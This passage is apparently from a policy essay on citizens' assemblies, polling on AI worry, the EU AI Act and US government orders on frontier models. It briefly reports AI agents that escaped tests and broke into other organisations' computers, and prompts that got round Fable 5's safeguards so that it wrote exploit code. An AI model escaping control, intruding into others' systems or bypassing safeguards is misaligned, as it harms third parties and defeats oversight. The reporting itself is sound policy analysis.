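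In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,000 Americans to vote on statements about the risks of AI. OpenAI had agreed to listen to the results. Citizens Foundation reports that participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including the five most popular. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that participants wanted regulation and worried about relying on systems that nobody fully understands. They cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. But voting on short statements involves much less study than a deliberative poll, and only six participants went on to discuss the results with OpenAI.

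Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. The event lasted about an hour, including discussion. Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky's old institute is now called. Before the talk, the typical listener estimated a 40–60% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar if nobody restrained the companies. Afterwards, the typical estimate was 60–80%.

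Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61% did not change their estimate. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised it and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it.

The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the only guest speaker had co-written the study. Kestin, who chaired the discussion, raised counterarguments, but there was no second expert who believed them. The results mainly show that newcomers' views are easy to change. A deliberative poll on extinction would need convincing witnesses on both sides, because otherwise it would measure how persuasive one witness was.

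A group in Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" studied AI for five weeks and agreed on recommendations in February 2026. It is unclear how well its members represented the public. One member thought that even a 2% or 5% risk to humanity was unacceptable. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) reports that the group didn't reach a common position on open weights, which some members favoured as a way to decentralise control.

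Experts have shown little interest in filling this gap. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare for much more powerful AI. The political theorist Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that their statement mentioned society only to say that it should benefit.

### Do people change their minds or move together?

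An average rating can rise because people reconsider or because they follow others. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If their ratings change to 3, 6 and 9, each has risen by one point. If they change to 6, 4 and 8, the average rises by the same amount, but Anna now rates the proposal higher than Ben does. Goyal and colleagues call this reordering "opinion mixing".

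They measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares who in each pair of people liked the proposal more before and after the discussion. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It is 1 when every pair keeps its order, and 1/3 in the example where Anna overtakes Ben, because two of the three pairs keep their order and one swaps.

In Meta's 2023 forum, tau was typically 0.33 among participants and 0.39 in the control group. This means that about 34% of pairs of participants swapped places, compared with about 31% of pairs in the control group, who had no discussion. Tau was lower among participants on 41 of 44 questions, and an earlier Meta forum on virtual reality had the same pattern on 69 of 71. Discussion therefore mixed opinions quite reliably, but not by much. Most of the mixing was probably due to people answering a little differently the second time.

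Mixing doesn't rule out conformity either. If discussion leads one small group to support a proposal and another to oppose it, many people swap places in the whole sample, even though each has only followed their own group.

Goyal and colleagues analysed the group discussions at a third event, held with American colleges in 2021. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements for how far each supported the proposal and how well the speaker justified it. When the statements in a group were supportive on average instead of neutral, the group's opinion moved 1.6 points further towards support on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was 1.2 points among members who had said nothing on the proposal. This looks like members following the group, but the link was stronger where speakers gave examples or described their experience, as one would expect if good arguments persuade people. New ideas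 made no measurable difference.

That event had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already convinced them. Participants probably do some of both. They also don't always end up agreeing. Disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions in the forum on virtual reality, but on only four of the 44 about chatbots.

### Who chooses the questions and who pays

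Organisers can decide much of the outcome by choosing the questions. Participants in Meta's forum could say whether people should have romantic relationships with chatbots, but not whether Meta should build more powerful models. In a citizens' jury, a small kind of assembly, about 20 Brussels residents considered an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a shortage. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) found that the jury's design had narrowed the problem. A group that has to set conditions for an AI system will find it hard to conclude that the city needs something else.

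Organisers usually reply that outsiders check their work. Academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing for the 2025 forum on agents, and some of them answered participants' questions. This protects participants from a biased briefing but does not add a question that the organisers left out. The Swiss members could choose their own issues, which solved that problem but spread four days over five subjects. Supporters and opponents of a technology could instead agree on the question before organisers select participants by lot.

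Company funding adds to the suspicion. Claudia Chwalisz, who works on citizens' assemblies, asks whether deliberation that AI companies commission about themselves can be real oversight or is a way of seeking legitimacy (DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*). She notes that the companies set the agenda and treat the results as advice, but she still thinks the experiments are worth building on. But the companies also make many of the decisions, so a forum they pay for can easily reach the people who can act on its conclusions.

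Later events partly support Chwalisz. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles that a model should follow, then trained a model on them. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than the standard version. But a small team inside Anthropic wrote the new set of principles that the company published in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself. The company was free to do without public advice, even though it had evidence that such advice could improve its product.

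### Small samples and advice that binds nobody

A result of 50% among the 52 Colorado participants has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if they were a perfect random sample. For the 202 national participants, the margin is about 7 points. Samples of these sizes can show a large majority but not a narrow one. Margins of error matter less for an assembly, whose purpose is to work out proposals rather than estimate a percentage.

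A more serious problem is that most people decline to take part. Fewer than 1% of the Norwegians the researchers selected participated. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* summarises a companion study, which found that the participants were still fairly representative and that young people and immigrants, who often don't vote, were well represented. More people were willing to come if they were paid more and did not have to state their opinions in public.

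Small groups also leave out nearly everyone else. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that newspapers and broadcasters can report a group's reasons as well as its conclusions, which should carry some weight with the public because the group resembles it. This depends on journalists considering a meeting of 40 people at a university newsworthy.

These assemblies have no binding power, and in 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, noted doubts about whether governments were able or willing to take the results seriously. Cambridge's residents had no binding power either, but the council that had appointed them took their advice. An assembly would have much of the same influence if the government promised to answer each recommendation by a certain date and give reasons for any refusal. Making its decisions binding would raise a new objection, because its members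 are unelected and voters could not remove them.

### What an assembly should decide

Citizens also have trouble with technical claims. After Meta's 2024 forum, participants understood some facts about AI better but still struggled with more technical points, such as why models make up false answers. Organizers should therefore not ask an assembly to judge questions such as whether three successful attacks out of ten prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good as Mythos 5.

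According to Pop Stefanija and Heyman, a question suits a citizens' jury when people have to make a choice, no answer is clearly right, and the choice involves values and trade-offs, not just technical matters. One such question is how much danger to hospitals would justify keeping a useful model from researchers. Experts can estimate the danger, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how much of it other people should have to accept.

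The same applies to deciding who bears losses. If a fraudster uses a copied voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, the loss could fall on the bank, the AI developer or the pensioner. An engineer can explain which of them could most easily have prevented the fraud. Whether that party should also pay is a question of fairness, which forty people with different incomes and experiences may well answer better than a panel of engineers.

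Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, because it requires speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. An assembly would also be too slow to handle emergencies, but it could set limits beforehand on what officials may do and judge afterwards whether they kept to them.

The incident with OpenAI's agents is a good test of this division. In June 2025, an assembly could have recommended that any alarm from a monitoring tool must stop a test until someone outside the team had looked at it. No assembly could have helped the staff on duty when such an alarm went off in June 2026. After the August reports, an assembly could have considered whether OpenAI had taken enough care with other people's computers.

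Answers to even suitable questions can come too late. Stanford took six months to publish its report on the October 2023 forum, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the leading models. The Swiss assembly needed about three months from its first meeting to its report. To save time, Landemore proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through chatbots, which could produce a first draft within months. Slower discussions and assemblies would then correct it. She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models would bring their own biases. The companies under discussion would also control the models that summarised the answers.

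A standing panel would also save time. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that randomly selected panels can reconvene quickly, and proposes separate juries for subjects such as safety and the economy. If testers found a more capable model, members who had already spent four days on AI hacking could spend a weekend on what had changed instead of starting again.

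## How public opinion changed as AI use spread

Forums and assemblies involve a few hundred people at a time. Everyone else forms a view of AI from the news, from other people and, increasingly, from using it. Polls since 2021 don't fit well with the idea that people stop worrying about AI once they are used to it, which would mean the public had to debate the risks early or lose interest. Nor do they fit well with the idea that people start worrying only after using it, in which case an early debate would attract few of them.

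### Worry and use in the United States

The polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel:

| Date | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
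| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021. This probably had little effect, because people gave almost the same answers to the current wording in December 2022.

Nearly all of the rise in concern came within eight months. ChatGPT was two weeks old at the time of the December 2022 survey, and by the following summer few Americans used it regularly. Conjointly's *Americans are using AI, but they still don’t trust it*, based on 14 surveys by a market-research firm, reports that frequent users of ChatGPT rose from 11% of Americans in June 2023 to 23% in December 2025. Those who had used it only once or a few times rose from 18% to 31%. Support for halting AI development did not weaken over the same 30 months. By February 2026, about half of American adults used a chatbot, and about a quarter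 used one every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*.

Most of the public's worry about AI arose before most of its use, so what people heard about AI in early 2023 is a likelier cause than their own experience with it. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and in May leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The polls can't show which news affected opinion most.

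Some opinions have kept changing even though overall concern about AI has held steady. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Only 5% expected more jobs in either survey. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that concern is still growing among young adults, who use AI more than older adults do.

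### India and other countries

Worry also jumped elsewhere in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes surveys by the polling company Ipsos in about 30 countries. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in 2025. But the share who thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks also rose, from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. Ipsos changed which countries it surveyed over the years, so the smaller differences may mean little.

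Two polls give different impressions of how worried Indians are about AI because Pew asks whether concern or excitement is stronger, while Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% of Americans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Ipsos (2026) found that 63% of Indians were nervous about AI and 79% were excited.

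Many Indians may not have formed a view yet. Pew Research Center found that only 14% had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of Americans. Ipsos found that nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country it surveyed. This may be similar to the American jump of 2023, although excitement also grew slightly in India, while it shrank in America.

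Such comparisons are weak evidence that using AI makes people less worried. In a 2025 survey, more than 80% of employees in India and China said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. But the survey was online, which favours young, urban and educated people in poorer countries. Countries also differ in how far people trust their governments to regulate AI. Only 31% of Americans trusted theirs to do so responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. People who think the authorities have AI under control have less reason to worry about it, however much they use it.

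### Whether using AI changes how people feel about it

Comparing users with non-users inside one country has a similar problem. People who dislike AI tend to avoid it, so users are probably more hopeful before they start. If they are calmer about AI than non-users, using it may not be the reason. According to Axios, men and highly educated people are more likely to know about AI and to be excited by it. Men were also over-represented among early ChatGPT users.

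At work, the selection can work in the opposite direction, because employees who fear for their jobs may learn to use AI to keep them. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, compared heavy and light users of AI at work and concluded that familiarity does not make people comfortable, and that heavy users take the threat to their own jobs more seriously. Their use of AI may have caused this concern or resulted from it.

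Following the same people over time avoids some of these difficulties. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on 114 people whose self-assessed dependence on AI rose over more than a year, while their positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened. The sample was small, and without a comparison group, news or fading novelty could explain the change. If the pattern is common, it adds to entrenchment, because people who depend on a technology and no longer feel strongly about it are unlikely to campaign to change it.

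By contrast, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative Swiss surveys, of 1,514 people before ChatGPT's launch and 1,488 after it, and finds that acceptance of AI fell. Like Pew's series, these surveys measure change across a whole country, so they don't show how much of it came from people using AI and how much from news about it.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, avoided the problem by assigning AI use at random. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three office tasks and told the other 537 not to. The tasks were improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text.

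Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it, and 5 to 8 points more likely to think it beneficial. On average, they were no more or less afraid of losing their jobs, but the results differed by sex. Among women, 13% of the control group feared that someone with better technological skills would replace them, compared with 7% of the ChatGPT group. Among men, the figures were 8% and 10% respectively.

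This is the best evidence that using AI itself reduces worry, but the effect may have worn off within days. The session typically took 28 minutes, and participants answered the questions straight after the tasks. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* adds that ChatGPT was still new at the time, and that people may feel their own jobs are at greater risk as companies use AI more widely. The calmer group was not necessarily better informed, since office tasks reveal little about what other models can do.

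Using AI could also slightly reduce people's concern without the change showing up in national polls. According to Conjointly, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT at least once rose from 29% to 54% between June 2023 and December 2025. If 7 to 10% of these new users stopped seeing AI as a threat, concern in the whole population would fall by only about two points. Pew's 2026 survey alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and one month of bad news could offset the drop.

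### What warnings do

People also react to what they read about AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI catastrophes. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

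Reading about catastrophes raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. That is as if about one reader in four had moved up a step. If such warnings distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The changes were:

| Rating of present harms | First experiment to measure it | June experiment |
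|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some results were likely to look impressive by chance. With a correction for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in May was the only sign of distraction, but it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes.

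Reading about a technology's dangers may affect people's politics differently from using it. Haslberger and colleagues cite a Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues (2022), in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. The British people who had just used ChatGPT became less supportive of limits and more supportive of government-funded training, perhaps because they expected AI to help them and hurt others. However, in a series of studies by Zhang (2022), information changed people's beliefs about automation without changing their policy preferences.

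Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that warnings about extinction can keep the public engaged. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They report that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern, and that their own tests confirmed this.

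A campaigner could reasonably conclude that talking about jobs will reach more people. But it may not make them think about loss of control, since concern about one risk doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

### When company leaders called for a slowdown

In September 2026, leaders of companies that build frontier models were among those issuing warnings. They called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage. The Irish Times, in *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), supported a slowdown but expected it to be practically and politically difficult.

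People would naturally worry more when a product's own makers call it dangerous. From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About 80% considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

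The poll found widespread anxiety, but it cannot show that the company leaders caused it. Pew had last asked its question in June, before their appeals, and "too fast" does not mean the same as "more concerned than excited". Even with identical polls in August and October, it would be hard to separate the effect of the appeals from that of the reports about OpenAI's agents, which were only weeks old. There is some reason to doubt that the appeals had a dramatic effect, because three years of alarming news had hardly changed Pew's results. The events of that summer and autumn, including the appeals, will be a plausible explanation if Pew repeats its question in 2027 and finds concern well above 52%.

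The poll shows that the president had persuaded few people. Among Republicans, his own party, 54% thought AI was developing too fast, as did 76% of Democrats. Only 31% of all adults approved of how he was handling AI.

### Jobs, data centres and the 2026 midterms

By the November 2026 midterm elections, AI had become an ordinary political issue, with local opponents, worried workers and wealthy donors. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres, where companies train and run their models, featured prominently in major races.

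Data centres are suited to political debate because each is in a particular place, as Harvard's laboratory was, and residents may have to share their electricity and water supply with it. A debate about one data centre can meet all three tests of usefulness. The decision is open until officials grant a permit, residents can learn enough to judge the effect on their town, and their councillors have to listen to them. A company can still build elsewhere if one town refuses it, but enough refusals would affect the whole industry. After the Democrats' victory in November, investors worried that construction would slow, according to Reuters.

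Concern about jobs drew people into the debate about AI who might never have joined one about superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture driverless trucks running day and night on the motorway he uses. About as many Americans wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

Companies and investors funded political groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules. Voters who saw both groups' advertisements were therefore hearing from people with stakes in competing companies.

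In the campaign, these newer issues may have drawn attention away from the gravest risks, since a candidate who spends a debate on electricity bills has less time to discuss dangerous capabilities. Most remedies for job losses, such as retraining, would do nothing about a model that attacks networks. But there is little sign that voters became less concerned about the gravest risks. Support for human control was about 80% even though jobs and data centres were already prominent issues, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also suggest that people can worry about several things at once.

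A greater danger may be that the new issues divide people who now agree. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. They disagree more about reducing environmental harm and about competing with other countries. Opposition to data centres is partly environmental, and the president's case against a slowdown is about China. If those two subjects come to dominate AI politics, voters may start to follow their party on human control as well.

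The interests could also complement each other. For example, a state could make the permit for a large data centre conditional on independent tests of the models trained there. Voters can already influence the permit decision, and this condition would link it to a risk that few of them can observe.

### Concern, knowledge and priority

A person can worry about AI without knowing much about it, or without caring enough to change their vote. The AI Index describes a panel that asked experts and the public for 68 forecasts about AI. On questions about AI's future abilities, the two groups agreed in only 9% of cases. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Yet the public is more pessimistic about the results. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 73% of American AI experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs. Many people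 are therefore worried about a weaker technology than the one experts expect.

Listening to experts argue may not correct this, because they leave much of each argument unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series about technology and other subjects. They found that 76% of the guests' 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Guests usually stated their facts and forecasts, but were much more likely to leave out definitions and judgements about what is good.

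Optimistic and pessimistic podcast guests seldom disagreed about values when discussing extinction. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how quickly dangerous capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. When discussing AI companions, guests differed more about what counts as real human connection. These are the opinions of one podcast's guests, and two people checked the models' work for only thirty of them. Still, the difference helps explain what the public can learn from the spread of chatbots. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year learns something relevant about companionship but almost nothing about whether people could regain control of a much more capable system.

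It is harder to measure how highly people prioritize AI than how concerned they are about it. Trippenbach and colleagues found in 2025 that AI ranked low beside other public issues, and warned that this leaves policy to elites and lobbyists. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson report a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, which suggests that its rank has risen since the 2025 finding. But people who expect AI to become a serious problem in that period may still vote on more immediate issues, such as food prices.

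Voters who do prioritize AI need a candidate to vote for. More Americans fear that federal regulation of AI will not go far enough (41%) than fear that it will go too far (27%). In September 2026, though, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job.

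## How public debate becomes regulation, and how long it takes

Voters who found a party they trusted on AI would still have to wait for its policies to take effect. A concern reaches the political agenda when someone with the power to propose a rule starts working on it. Officials then draft a proposal and usually invite comments, and legislators amend it and vote. Specialists write technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and a regulator enforces the result. A rule can stall at any of these steps. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law on AI so far, had problems at several of them.

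### How the AI Act became law

A subject can stay on the political agenda for years without producing binding rules. AI was on the EU's agenda well before ChatGPT. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. At least 26 of them had ties to large technology companies, according to *How the State Built This AI Moment*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis. The group produced a voluntary checklist that companies could use to assess themselves. In 2019 the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch complained that companies join ethical debates of this kind to delay laws that would disrupt their business.

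The European Commission proposed a law on 21 April 2021 that sorted AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment and policing. It left out general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks. The New Atlantis attributes this partly to lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the businesses using their systems to carry the responsibility.

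The European Parliament and the member states' governments were still discussing the proposed AI Act when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next year they added rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted these rules late in 2023 because they wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

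Most of the act's rules started later. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Developers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 fall below this threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk, and has said it is reviewing the figure.

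The high-risk rules then stalled, partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards. In July 2026 an amending law moved the main deadlines for these rules to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission gained the power to enforce on 2 August 2026.

### The first enforcement case

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the agents that had broken into other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the act's first test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the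 Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The case may fail because the act exempts research. The agents escaped during tests, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved, so lawyers dispute whether the act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The legislators who wrote the exemption were presumably thinking of experiments that stay inside the laboratory. If the Commission loses this argument, legislators may have to amend the act, which would start the process again with a new proposal.

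### Sixty-four months and half a year

The AI Act was proposed in April 2021, and the first enforcement powers over general-purpose models began 64 months later, in August 2026. In 2026, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. At that pace, they could catch up with the leading models at least nine times while a law like the AI Act moves from proposal to enforcement.

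| Process | Measured from and to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens' assembly | First meeting to published report | About 3 months |
| Open-weight lag in cyber skills | Closed model to equally capable open-weight model | 4–7 months |
| EU response to the agent incidents | OpenAI's admission to a possible formal investigation | 5–6 months |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT's launch to enforcement powers | 44 months |
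| AI Act, general-purpose models | Original proposal to enforcement powers | 64 months |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Original proposal to first postponed deadline | 80 months |

In some respects, the comparison makes the law look slower than it was. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so counting from ChatGPT's launch is fairer. The duties also applied a year before the Commission could enforce them, and companies often start complying before anyone can fine them.

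More importantly, legislators have to create a regulator only once. If a developer releases a dangerous model in 2027, the Commission will already have its powers, so the delay will be the time an investigation takes. In the case of the agents, the Commission took about five months to get close to opening an investigation, which is about as long as the open-weight lag. A decision or a fine would take longer.

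The lag also matters much less for a rule that stays useful after a capability has spread, such as one about banks' security checks.

Somebody still has to turn an assembly's recommendations into a rule, so the assembly's three months can't replace the law's 64 months. But an assembly can meet while a law is being drafted, so it need not lengthen the process. The EU could have held several assemblies on general-purpose AI between ChatGPT's launch and the deal of December 2023, while the text was still open to change.

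### Who answers a consultation

Governments more often ask for the public's opinion through a written consultation, which anyone may answer. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three about AI. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, Colombia about a plan for adopting AI ethically, and the United States about open-weight models. The answers came from these groups:

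| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 510 (447 public) | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies and trade associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities and think tanks | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Non-profit organisations | 15% | 5% | 4% |

The Colombian figures are not quite comparable, because the form asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor who answered privately would count as academia. But participation was very low everywhere. About one person or organisation per million inhabitants answered in the United States and Colombia, and about 19 per million in Australia. In the EU, the Commission's 2020 consultation, held before it proposed the AI Act, received 1,215 responses, or about three per million inhabitants. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, 406 of these came from individuals and 352 from companies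 and business associations.

Aaronson and Moreno blame the governments, which published background material but did little to tell ordinary people that the consultations existed. They add that the few people who respond to such calls tend to be policy insiders, who already have other ways to be heard. They also found little evidence that officials used the answers.

The American case is less clear. Many of the anonymous respondents strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the agency that had asked for comments recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting open weights immediately. That was roughly what those respondents wanted, but the agency might have reached the same conclusion without them. It also heard mostly from people who already cared about the subject, as GM Nation? did.

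### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

A government can act much faster if it already has the legal power. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday evening the US government had made it withdraw both. The two were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

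Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about the findings. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own AI models.

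At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had been given 90 minutes. An American official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

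On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

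The danger may have been small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including several much weaker ones and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not affect. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government published no evidence that could be used to check Anthropic's account.

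The government also did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the order probably relied on a 2018 export control law. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department had often done this for sales of computer chips to China, but it had never used the power so broadly.

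Only the government and a few companies knew about this order beforehand, so nobody else could debate it. People had already debated such powers in general terms. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of advanced models by outsiders. Criticism of the order itself came after it was issued, when cybersecurity experts organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to reverse it, according to Hendrix in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. The government could still reverse the order at that point, but it is unclear whether the letter had any effect.

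The government's speed would have been valuable if the danger had been serious. It acted three days after the release, months before anyone was likely to publish an equally capable open-weight model. But the order also cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent process. If legislators passed such a law before an emergency, they could take their time debating it, and officials could then use it within days.

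### A federal review with secret rules

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on the review of new models. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Some officials had wanted much stricter rules. Lawfare reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested requiring developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must for a new medicine. The president and his advisers settled these questions among themselves, and he signed the order in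 private.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. Developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber skills. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

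On 4 August officials showed the finished framework, which they did not intend to publish, to invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attendees said it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defined neither term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It reportedly left out open-weight models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished in September.

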